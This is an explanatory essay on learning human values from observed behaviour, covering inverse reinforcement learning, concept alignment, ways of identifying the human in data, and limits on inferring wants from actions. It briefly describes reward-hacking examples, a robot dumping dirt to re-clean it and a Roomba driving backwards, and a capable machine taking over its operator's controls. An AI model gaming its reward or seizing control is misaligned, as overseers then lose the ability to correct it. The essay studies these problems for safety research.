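# Learning what a human is and what wanting is, as a step towards learning human values from observation

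## What learning values from behaviour takes for granted

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a machine works out what people value from data, so that nobody has to write the values down. In practice the data are mostly records of what people do, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes inference from behaviour as still the main method. The approach is attractive because goals written by hand can lead to behaviour nobody wanted. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. In the 2022 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a real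 case. A programmer connected his Roomba to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba started driving backwards.

Daniel Dewey proposed value learning with much stronger machines in mind. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, starts from I. J. Good's theory that an ultraintelligent machine would improve itself repeatedly, after which the fate of human values would depend on that machine's goals. A reinforcement learner, meaning an agent built to collect as much of a reward signal as it can, has the wrong sort of goal, because people do not want a reward signal maximised. Dewey's alternative is an agent that starts out unsure what to aim at. It has a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores a whole history of the agent's dealings with the world, and it weighs each one by how probable that history makes it:

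value of a history h = Σ P(U | h) × U(h), summed over every U in the pool

The agent then picks actions that lead, on average, to histories of high value. Dewey claims that such an agent can learn any utility function if its designers give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function. Most of the difficulty is in supplying that idea.

### Working back from actions to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the best-known way of filling it in. An observer (the machine) watches a demonstrator (the person) and estimates the reward function that would explain the demonstrator's choices. In Stuart Russell's 1998 definition, which Ramachandran and Amir quote in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), the observer starts with measurements of the demonstrator's behaviour over time, measurements of the demonstrator's sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

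The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- A, the set of actions open to the demonstrator.
- T, a transition function, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The last component is a reward function R, which in general assigns a number to each state and action. In IRL, it represents what the demonstrator wants. Ramachandran and Amir let it depend only on the state, because IRL data usually carry little information about the value of actions themselves.

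Their method is Bayes' theorem applied to reward functions:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the observer's prior, its opinion before it has watched anyone. The likelihood, P(behaviour | R), needs a theory of how wants turn into actions, and here the theory is that people choose well but noisily. Write Q*(s, a, R) for the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly ever after, if R is what she wants. Then

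P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a, R)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of the available actions add up to 1. The number α expresses the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's competence. At α = 0 she chooses at random; as α grows she almost always takes the best action. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that her way of choosing stays fixed over time, so the likelihood of a long record is the product of the likelihoods of its single steps.

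In an invented example, a woman at her front door can take her umbrella or leave it, and the chance of rain is 70 per cent. The observer considers two reward functions, initially equally probable. Under the first, getting wet has a reward of −2 and carrying the umbrella has a reward of −0.4, so taking it is worth −0.4 and leaving it is worth 0.7 × −2 = −1.4. Under the second, she does not mind rain and carrying the umbrella has a reward of −1, so taking it is worth −1 and leaving it is worth 0. She takes the umbrella. With no discounting and α set to 2, that choice has a probability of 0.88 under the first reward function and 0.12 under the second, so the observer now puts 88 per cent on the first. After three such mornings, the figure is above 99 per cent. With α at 0.5, it would be only 62 per cent after one morning.

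A third candidate is that she likes how the umbrella looks on her arm (worth 1) and is indifferent to rain. This also gives her choice a probability of 0.88, so watching her on more identical mornings would never distinguish it from the first candidate, though watching her on a cloudless one would help. Ramachandran and Amir make the same point with a four-state example in which at least three kinds of reward function fit a single policy. This is why they want a probability distribution over rewards instead of the single answer that earlier IRL algorithms returned.

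They tested the method on random decision processes of 10 to 1,000 states, with two kinds of simulated demonstrator, one that had stopped learning a little short of the best policy and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates came closer to the true rewards than those of the earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Russell. This is good evidence that the inference works, but it doesn't test any step before the inference, because the observer received the behaviour as a list of pairs, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, with every state and action already identified.

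Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative IRL, which turns observation into a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter that determines it. This gives the human a reason to teach, for example by showing where the spare coffee is, and the robot a reason to ask. The robot still sees the current state and the human's action at every step.

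A second experiment by Ramachandran and Amir shows more clearly what the list contains. They generated adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure, and described each state by the agent's position and a set of yes-or-no facts with names like hasKey and doorLocked. The objects came from a database of common-sense knowledge. They assumed that states differing in one such fact tend to have similar rewards. For instance, whether the door is locked stops mattering once the agent has the treasure. The assumption is sensible, but it works only because a person had already divided the dungeon into keys, doors and treasure.

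### Concepts, words and world-models

A concept, as used here, is a way of grouping things or situations that a mind uses to predict, plan and judge. Someone with the concept of rain groups drizzle with a cloudburst, expects to get wet in either, and dresses accordingly. The word "rain" is a label for that group, but the same label can be used for a different group. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that had learned to use the label "wolf" for the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Testing it only on photographs of wolves in snow would not have revealed the error.

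Rane and colleagues take the philosophical version of this from W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean rabbit, a stage in the life of a rabbit, or an undetached part of one, and Quine argued that all of these fit any evidence the linguist could collect from the speaker's behaviour. According to Rane and colleagues, people understand each other anyway because they bring similar senses and experience to their words, even if one person pictures a sweet red apple and another a tart green one. A person and a machine have less of this in common.

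A missing concept can also be mistaken for a difference in values. Young children who see the same amount of juice poured into a squat glass and a tall one believe the tall glass holds more. Rane and colleagues point out that such a child and an adult may disagree about how to divide the juice fairly. Both may want equal shares, but an observer who doesn't know how the child sees the glasses could easily attribute the child's protest to greed.

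A world-model is a mind's or machine's internal account of what exists and how it behaves. The transition function T is a very small one. A world-model's ontology is the set of kinds of things it contains, such as atoms, or people and chairs. Two world-models can make the same predictions even if their ontologies have nothing in common. A latent variable is a quantity in a world-model that the mind or machine infers but never observes directly, such as another person's happiness. In the umbrella case, the woman's reward function is a latent variable for the observer, and so is her own estimate of the chance of rain, which may differ from the forecaster's 70 per cent.

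### An umbrella on film

If a camera in the woman's hallway replaces the tidy list, the observer starts from video instead. In the video, she walks to the door, looks out of the window beside it, turns back, takes an umbrella from the stand and goes out. Each frame at ordinary high-definition resolution is about six million numbers, and ten seconds of video is roughly a billion and a half. An observer given only these numbers lacks three things that the textbook observer had from the start.

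The observer needs to know which part of the data is the human. The hallway film also contains a coat on a hook, a reflection in a mirror, a shadow, and perhaps a dog. A decision process separates the demonstrator's actions, A, from what the world does in response, T, so the observer must already know where the demonstrator ends and the world begins. If it counts the door as part of her, it will treat a draught slamming the door as one of her choices. The literature has often passed over this step. In a comment on Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader listed reasons why learning values from data might fail as badly as writing them down, including the difficulty of pointing at what "the human" is. Shah replied that the next four posts in his series made nearly all of the reader's points, but named this one as an exception.

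Once the observer has found her, it must treat her movements as the expression of a want. Ramachandran and Amir assume this by supposing that the demonstrator is trying to maximise her total reward. The film alone doesn't establish it. With enough data and computing power, an observer could predict the path of her hand from muscles and momentum, as it predicts the swing of the door, and never represent her as wanting anything. Charlie Steiner, who wrote a series of essays on the problem in 2019, had once assumed that the right model of humans, trained to predict them accurately, would also learn their values. In *Training human models is an unsolved problem* he rejects this assumption because any model expressive enough to learn human values can also predict humans by means other than the ones humans use. He wants a machine that takes the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's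 term for predicting something by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

The observer also needs terms to describe what she wants. A person would say that she expects rain and wants to stay dry, so she takes her umbrella. None of these things is labelled in the film, which may not even show rain, only a glance at a window. A reward function assigns numbers to states, so the observer can attribute to her only wants that its description of states can express. If the states are arrays of pixels, "dry" is a very complicated function of millions of brightness values. Simpler functions fit the footage equally well, such as one that rewards an empty umbrella stand or a long dark shape near her right hand.

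If the observer describes the woman as having desires, it also has to describe the things around her in terms that fit those desires. In *The artificial intentional stance*, Steiner explains why it can't keep whatever description of the world predicts best, which he calls its "native ontology", and just add a rule that this one object has desires. Someone who thinks of a friend as wanting to eat a strawberry doesn't model the strawberry in terms of particle physics. They think of it as something people can get hold of and eat, and of eating as something people do for reasons. The same goes for rain and umbrellas. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner adds that seeing people as having desires requires a suitable level of abstraction, and that no single level is the true one. Finding what a person's terms correspond to in a different world-model is now known as the pointers problem.

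How much it matters that an observer has the wrong concepts depends on what its designers want from it. Shah notes that much work on IRL aims at imitation, where the best result is a machine that performs as well as the person it copied. An imitator that has confused staying dry with having a long dark shape near the hand will still do tolerably well, because it will keep fetching umbrellas. Ambitious value learning, a term Shah takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, tries to capture what humans care about in a utility function, so that a machine can do better than people would have done for themselves. A machine with this aim may offer a raincoat or a lift if it has the right concept, but a walking stick if it has the wrong one. De Font-Reaulx adds that people care about far more than their actions can ever show, so the observer has to extend a limited sample to cases nobody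 has demonstrated. He thinks this can be done, because human values have a rational structure that allows an observer to infer some values from others. But the observer still has to decide which cases belong together, and it does so using the concepts it already has.

Several writers have concluded that machines need humanlike concepts, though they ask for different things. In a paper for a 2015 workshop, Kaj Sotala, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), observed that nobody can formally define well-being or rights and suggested that machines might learn such concepts by using criteria like the human brain's. The Future of Life Institute's summary of a grant to Sotala, *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning* (2023), states that understanding human values requires concepts similar to those humans have. In 2019, Steiner wanted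 the machine to think of humans as humans do. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), argued that what people value are latent variables in their own world-models. Mitchell's column calls a grasp of humanlike concepts "an essential first step" towards teaching machines ethical ones. Rane and colleagues argued in 2023, partly from experiments, that aligning concepts is a prerequisite for aligning values, and in *Concept Alignment* they say that it has to happen before anyone can attempt to align values. Sotala's premise would allow a machine to learn its concepts and values together, each correcting the other, but Rane and colleagues' claim rules this out.

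## Picking the human out of the data

Like the textbook observer, the robot in cooperative IRL receives the human's actions already separated from everything else. Charlie Steiner objected in 2019 that the process that produces the robot's inputs is the entire universe. For example, the woman in the hallway takes her umbrella because it is raining, and she owns one because a shop sold it to her. An observer has to choose which part of that process to model as the agent, and Steiner saw no guarantee that the part would correspond to the human.

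A machine that can model only a little of the world might settle on something smaller than a person, such as a hand. A more capable machine could settle on something larger, such as the woman and the local weather treated as a single agent. In the machine's data, this agent often produces rain and an open umbrella together. A reward function that values the combination fits the data well, and a machine that acted on it would count a rainy morning with the umbrella open as a success.

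Designers can try to pick out the human through an interface, a classifier, the process that generated some body of data, or a test for agency.

### Whoever holds the controls

The simplest method is to choose a channel, such as a keyboard, a joystick or a user account, and define the human as whoever operates it. The observer logs each signal and the circumstances in which it occurred, and treats the signals as the human's actions. The observer needs no information about what a person looks like. Any program that learns a user's tastes from her clicks works this way.

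The definition also covers a cat on the keyboard, a child with a parent's phone and a thief with a stolen password. A designer can add a face scan, but then the scan, rather than the interface, picks out the human. Even when the right person is typing, the wants may belong to someone else. A clerk who orders five hundred umbrellas for a hotel has no use for them herself. If the program offers her three suggestions and she clicks on one, her click depends partly on how the program chose them.

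The definition gets worse as the machine gets more capable. A robot that can reach the keyboard can press the keys itself and take over the controls. The definition doesn't rule this out, because it describes only a position that a human happens to occupy.

### A classifier trained on labelled people

Designers can instead show the machine examples. People mark the humans in a large set of images, engineers train a neural network to reproduce the marks, and the observer treats anything the network picks out as a possible demonstrator. This would probably work on the hallway film. A good network would outline the woman and skip the coat, though it might also outline her reflection in the mirror. But the outline doesn't settle what counts as her action. It may include the umbrella in her hand, but it leaves out the door she is pushing.

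A classifier can fail to recognise people who are indisputably human, as well as disputed cases such as embryos or brain emulations. In June 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by their content, had labelled photographs of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. Blocking a label prevents the insult but doesn't by itself correct how the classifier groups the images. A value learner that relied on a classifier with this fault would leave some people out of its evidence about what humans want, and its designers might not notice, since the remaining data would look normal.

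A misclassification also preceded a death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a record of how the software classified her, second by second:

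| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other by turns | standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
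| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software sorted objects into four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of driving along that lane. An object in the class "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians got no explicit goal either unless they were near a crosswalk, and there was no crosswalk where the woman was crossing. Each time the software changed her class, it also discarded her earlier positions. As a result, it never detected that she was walking across the road, although it had her in view for more than five seconds.

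The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the missing crosswalk and to a design that didn't account for jaywalkers. If that is right, the software's concept of a pedestrian depended partly on where pedestrians are supposed to be, much as the image classifier's concept of a wolf depended on snow. With the right label, the software might have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but only if it had kept that label.

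The case is better evidence of how such a classifier can go wrong than of how much harm the error did. The NTSB names the car's human operator as the probable cause, since she was looking at her phone and would otherwise probably have had time to react. It also blames Uber's poor safety culture, among other things. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted braking system during automated driving. In simulations by Volvo, the manufacturer, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. A machine meant to learn a person's values needs information about where she wants to go, whereas a car can avoid hitting her with little of it.

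### The process behind the data

Some early proposals tried to do without labels. They took a large body of data that one person produced and defined the person as the simplest process that would have produced it. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. With this definition, nobody has to specify what a human looks like or where one ends. If the program captures the person, a machine could use it to work out how she would answer questions she was never asked.

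A definition like this is useful if a machine must rely on a person's judgement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying a machine's goal through a procedure for arriving at values instead of a list of them. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives a precise version, which refers to what a particular person would decide in an imagined situation with a computer to help her. Christiano thought it was the first exact statement of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

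Four months earlier, Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had described how formal definitions of a human can fail. If the universe follows simple deterministic laws, the shortest program may be one that simulates the whole universe and then reads off the data at the right place. The two candidates can be compared by length:

- a description of the person alone, which has to cover a brain with something like a hundred trillion connections
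- a description of the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, plus directions to the person

The directions are short, since a thousand bits are enough to name any point in the observable universe and its history, even at the smallest scale physicists use. So if the laws and the starting state are also short, the universe is the shorter description. Its output would match the data perfectly, but the designers would have learned nothing about the person in particular, because the program has no separate part for her that they could put a new question to. This is a mathematical form of Steiner's objection that the process that generated the data is the whole universe.

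Christiano also considers that somebody with far greater resources might be simulating the person. The simulator could foresee the experiment and alter her surroundings to get the data they wanted. Changing the measure of complexity or the model of computation might remove some of these hazards, but apparently not all of them.

No real machine can search through simulations of entire universes, so the hazards apply literally only to an ideal reasoner, but a milder version applies to any good predictor. To predict a woman's emails, it helps to model the colleagues she is answering, her calendar and her spelling checker. The better the model predicts, the more of these it is likely to contain. One reply is that a rough description of a person is enough if the machine uses it only to find people and ask them what they want. This lowers the standard for the description, but it must still pick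 out the people rather than other things in the model, such as their spelling checkers.

### Testing for agency

Another approach is to look for anything that behaves as though it is pursuing a goal, without first describing humans. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation by comparing two explanations of a system that receives a sequence of inputs x and returns a sequence of outputs y.

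A device is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next output on the basis of the inputs and outputs so far. An agent is a utility function, together with the policy of taking one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know which device or which agent it might be dealing with, so it takes a weighted average over all the candidates of each kind:

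M_device(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x), summed over devices d

M_agent(y | x) = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x), summed over utility functions u

Here π_u(y | x) is the probability that an agent with utility function u would produce those outputs. If the observer initially considers agents and devices equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_agent(y | x) / (M_agent(y | x) + M_device(y | x))

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the square ahead and their own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Each agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the negative logarithm of the probability of its path was 18.01 for devices and 37.48 for agents. A lower figure means a better explanation, and this difference puts the chance that the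 triangle was an agent at a few in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the figures were 18.16 for devices and 11.31 for agents, so the path was about 940 times as probable if the triangle was an agent. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It gave a 92 per cent probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device.

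In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to the green one. When each agent could have only one goal, devices explained this path much better than agents did (64.49 against 92.14, where lower is better). Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agents' figure fell to 30.30, making agents the better explanation. The woman who turns back at her front door could cause the same error, because an observer with too rigid an idea of wanting will classify people who change their minds as devices.

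Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system", so their method needs to be given the boundary between agent and environment. In the grid world, a designer has already defined the triangle and the balloons as separate things. An observer could apply the formula to many candidate boundaries in the hallway and keep those that score well. But the woman with her umbrella might well score about as highly as the woman without it, and the formula doesn't determine which of them is the demonstrator.

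*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two other objections. Comparing explanations is of little use when a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as taking or leaving an umbrella once, because there is hardly anything to explain. The comparison also considers only what the system actually did, so it may mistake objects that suit a purpose by chance for agents. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit, by contrast, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

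Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, and it ends up where it intended only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, 0.30. Now move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 per cent of the time. The two chances change places, and a mouse that knows about the move will go left.

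Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding agents by experiment. The experimenter starts with a list of variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, meaning the rule that determines its value from the variables that affect it. For the position, this is the slipperiness of the ice. The procedure then runs as follows:

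1. Change one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and record which other mechanisms respond. The mouse's rule for choosing responds both to the ice and to the location of the cheese.
2. Repeat the change after cutting the changed variable off from everything it affects. If position no longer makes any difference to getting cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so it cared about position only as a means. It still responds to changes in how it gets cheese, so it cares about cheese for its own sake.
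3. Cut the responding variable off from its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer moves it anywhere, its rule for choosing stops responding, which marks the choice as a decision.
4. Assign decisions and the goals they respond to, once connected in this way, to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the procedure recovers the correct diagram of agents, decisions and goals. One assumption is that every agent makes the best possible choice after every change, but people don't always do this. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions, but it may also report some that don't exist.

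A bigger limitation for an observer of humans is that the procedure needs experiments, and the observer has only a film of past mornings. Kenton and colleagues leave to future work the question of when agents can be found from observation alone. Everyday life supplies some of the variation that an experiment would. On windy days the umbrella turns inside out and no longer keeps the woman dry. If she leaves it at home on those days, that is evidence that she is adapting to what it does. But the observer can't hold everything else fixed. Wind also makes an umbrella unpleasant to carry, so she might be leaving it at home for that reason instead.

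The results also depend on which variables are on the list. If the list omits what an agent cares about, the procedure labels the variables that lead to it as goals. For example, if the list for the hallway includes "umbrella in hand" but not "dry", the procedure will label having an umbrella in her hand as the woman's goal. If the list omits her decision but includes the movement of the door, the procedure can label the door's movement as the decision. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and give advice on choosing variables, but they have no algorithm for it. The procedure can identify which variables belong to an agent only after an observer has divided the scene into suitable variables, so the problem of concepts arises before the procedure can be used.

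### Agents that aren't human

A perfect test for agency would pick out far more than people, including firms and mice. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". They treat the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as a clear case for the intentional stance. Although the network only reacts to board positions, its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

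Kenton and colleagues would disagree about AlphaGo's network, at least once its training is over. A trained network with fixed weights usually won't change its behaviour when its actions start to have different effects, so it isn't an agent by their definition. The network and its training process together do count as an agent. The same applies to a thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, but designers who knew about the replacement would have built a different thermostat. People meet the definition on their own. If someone tells the woman that her umbrella leaks, she can change her plans immediately.

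This ease of adaptation makes humans very clear examples of agents, but it doesn't distinguish them from everything else. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (March 2025) adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents* under the name "functional agency", and notes that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. The looser conditions suit the paper's purpose of describing systems made up of humans and AI agents together, but they are unsuited to picking out the humans in such a system, since the AI agents are supposed to meet them as well.

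Non-human agents can also have people as parts. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning program with two components, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward they will bring. They find two agents in the program when they use a detailed list of variables and one when they use a coarser list, and they regard both descriptions as accurate. By the same reasoning, an observer watching an office could find one firm or forty employees, depending on how finely it describes the office. If it mistakes the firm for the human it is meant to learn from, it will attribute the firm's desire for higher profits to that human.

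Software that adapts to people also makes it harder to pick the human out of the data. Kenton and colleagues examine a recommender system that models its users from their past behaviour and shows them content to get clicks. If people's opinions changed differently after they saw the recommended content, the system would learn to recommend different things. By their test, it is therefore influencing its users' opinions in a goal-directed way. A value learner that studied the users' clicks would be studying the joint product of two kinds of agent, the human users and the recommender.

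An obvious remedy is to combine the methods, using a classifier to find the human bodies and then a test for agency to determine which of their movements are decisions, so that a stumble doesn't count as a choice. This seems more promising than either method alone, and it would exclude the firm and the recommender. But it would still miss anyone the classifier missed and need a good list of variables.

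Another difficulty arises in cooperative IRL itself. When Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to this game, it assigned all the decisions, including the robot's, to one agent, because it separates agents by their goals and here the human and the robot share a goal. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope that a later version can tell the two apart, perhaps by checking what each can remember.

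The error shows that finding an agent depends closely on working out what it wants. Orseau and colleagues have to sum over the goals something might have to calculate the probability that it is an agent, and Kenton and colleagues identify a decision by the goal it responds to. An observer using either method has to start interpreting the woman's behaviour before it has finished deciding what is part of her.

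## Reading behaviour as wanting

An observer that has found the woman in the hallway, and knows which movements are hers, still has to work out what she wants. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance uses what it is for, which is how people know, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy those wants if the beliefs were true.

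Predicting behaviour from the intentional stance takes far less work than predicting it from physics. If the woman has a train at nine, a neighbour can predict that she will be on the platform by then, even if he doesn't know which streets she will take. A physicist would have to calculate every step, and start again if the woman came to a closed road.

IRL reverses this reasoning and infers what she wants from what she does. Reasoning in either direction depends on her acting sensibly. If she doesn't, the observer needs a separate account of how her wants turn into actions, and can't get it from her actions alone.

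### One cup of tea

A friend offers the woman tea or coffee, and she takes tea. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of two things. One is her reward function R. The other is a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy π, meaning a rule that gives an action for every situation. The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases. The observer sees only the result, p(R) = π, and any planner and reward function that combine to give π are compatible with what it sees. For the tea, these include:

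| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | tea |
| anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | tea |
| habit: picks tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | tea |

In the first row she likes tea. In the second she dislikes it and reliably gets what she doesn't want. In the third she wants nothing and takes tea automatically. A machine built to help her would bring tea in the first case, hide it in the second and do nothing in the third.

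More observations would normally settle such a question. The friend could charge double for the tea or serve it cold, which works well if the observer knows her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the familiar ambiguities in IRL are either harmless, such as whether to multiply every reward by ten, or disappear once the observer has watched her in enough environments. To show that this ambiguity is different, they suppose that the observer already knows her entire policy, so watching her more would add nothing. They then prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy, as the habit does. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

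Acting cautiously doesn't solve the machine's problem either. The machine's regret is the reward it misses by following its own policy instead of the best one. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann use, implies that whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't choose

The anti-rational explanation looks contrived, so one might hope that a preference for simple explanations would get rid of it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), again the length of the shortest program. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can obtain the woman's policy by running one on the other, which takes only a short extra program:

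K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

Anyone who has the policy can in turn write down the habit explanation, by adding a planner that always returns this policy and a reward of 0 for everything:

K(habit, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₂

Together these give K(habit, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂ for every compatible pair. Both constants are small, so no explanation of her behaviour, even the true one, can be much simpler than the claim that she acts from habit and wants nothing.

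The other two rows do about as well. Extended to her whole life, the first row becomes a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, together with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. If she goes out without her keys, then on this account she wanted to go out without them. The second row reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner. The same reversal works on any explanation, because every planner p has an opposite planner, which does with a reward function what p does with its negative. So whatever the observer's best account of her wants, an account with exactly the opposite wants fits equally well and is about equally simple.

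An observer that weighs explanations by simplicity typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. If the sensible explanation is 20 bits longer than the habit explanation, it starts out about a million times less probable, and no observation can change that ratio, because the two always predict the same thing. This would hardly matter in physics, since either of two theories that predict exactly the same data will do for making predictions, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, points out. But a machine that acts on a reward function uses it to choose actions as well as to predict, and each of the three explanations of the tea calls for a different action.

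The result assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and the environment, and starts with a ready-made list of states and actions, all of which help the observer. It also assumes that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that it can briefly express steps like "run this planner on this reward function". The result would fail in a language designed so that the single character 0 stands for the woman's true planner and reward function. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, though it is hard to believe that an observer would happen to use that one.

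The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it without proving it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's irrationality would have to state how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them, and some change their minds when a psychologist argues with them. This suggests that the sensible explanation contains a lot of information that the policy doesn't. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation is only as simple as the others, so simplicity still can't distinguish it from its opposite.

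The theorem counts against the hope that enough data and a general bias towards simple models would be sufficient. According to the paper's appendix, using measures of complexity that include running time doesn't solve the problem. The theorem doesn't describe how today's IRL programs fail, because no working system searches over all possible planners.

### What has to be added

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody could deduce from observation alone. One such assumption, that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, rules out the anti-rational tea drinker. Another, that people seldom go to trouble over things they don't care about, counts against the habit. Asking the woman doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. Her reply that she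 likes tea is more behaviour, which an anti-rational planner could also have produced, so believing her takes a further assumption, though a sensible one.

People constantly make such judgements about each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Infants already attribute goals to others in their first year. These shared assumptions might be few and simple, but people apply them without being able to state them.

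Looking inside a person would, in principle, help show what they want. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. She loses only if he has the last two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. Either would explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could see whether it estimated the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when that chance was above one half or below it.

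This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning. The variables in a human brain have no labels, so the observer would first have to find out which of its own concepts, if any, matched them.

A correct split wouldn't be enough to make the machine safe, either. Suppose the machine knows what Alice wants and that she often fails to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the reward would go up if the machine could take over her decisions and make her pursue her own reward function perfectly. Their framework has no term yet for her right to decide for herself.

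### The thermostat

All this assumes that some splits are more reasonable than others and that the problem is to find one. Charlie Steiner doubts that there is a single right answer. His example is a thermostat with one sensor, one set point and one switch for the furnace. It seems natural to say that it wants the house to be at the set temperature. But if someone blocks the vents to the upstairs rooms, the thermostat does nothing about it, and from then on it behaves as though it wanted only the downstairs to be warm. An observer can cover both cases by saying, for example, that it wants to raise its output signal when the input voltage is lower than the voltage set by the dial. Each such correction makes the description accurate in more environments but less like a description of a want, until the observer may as well use physics instead.

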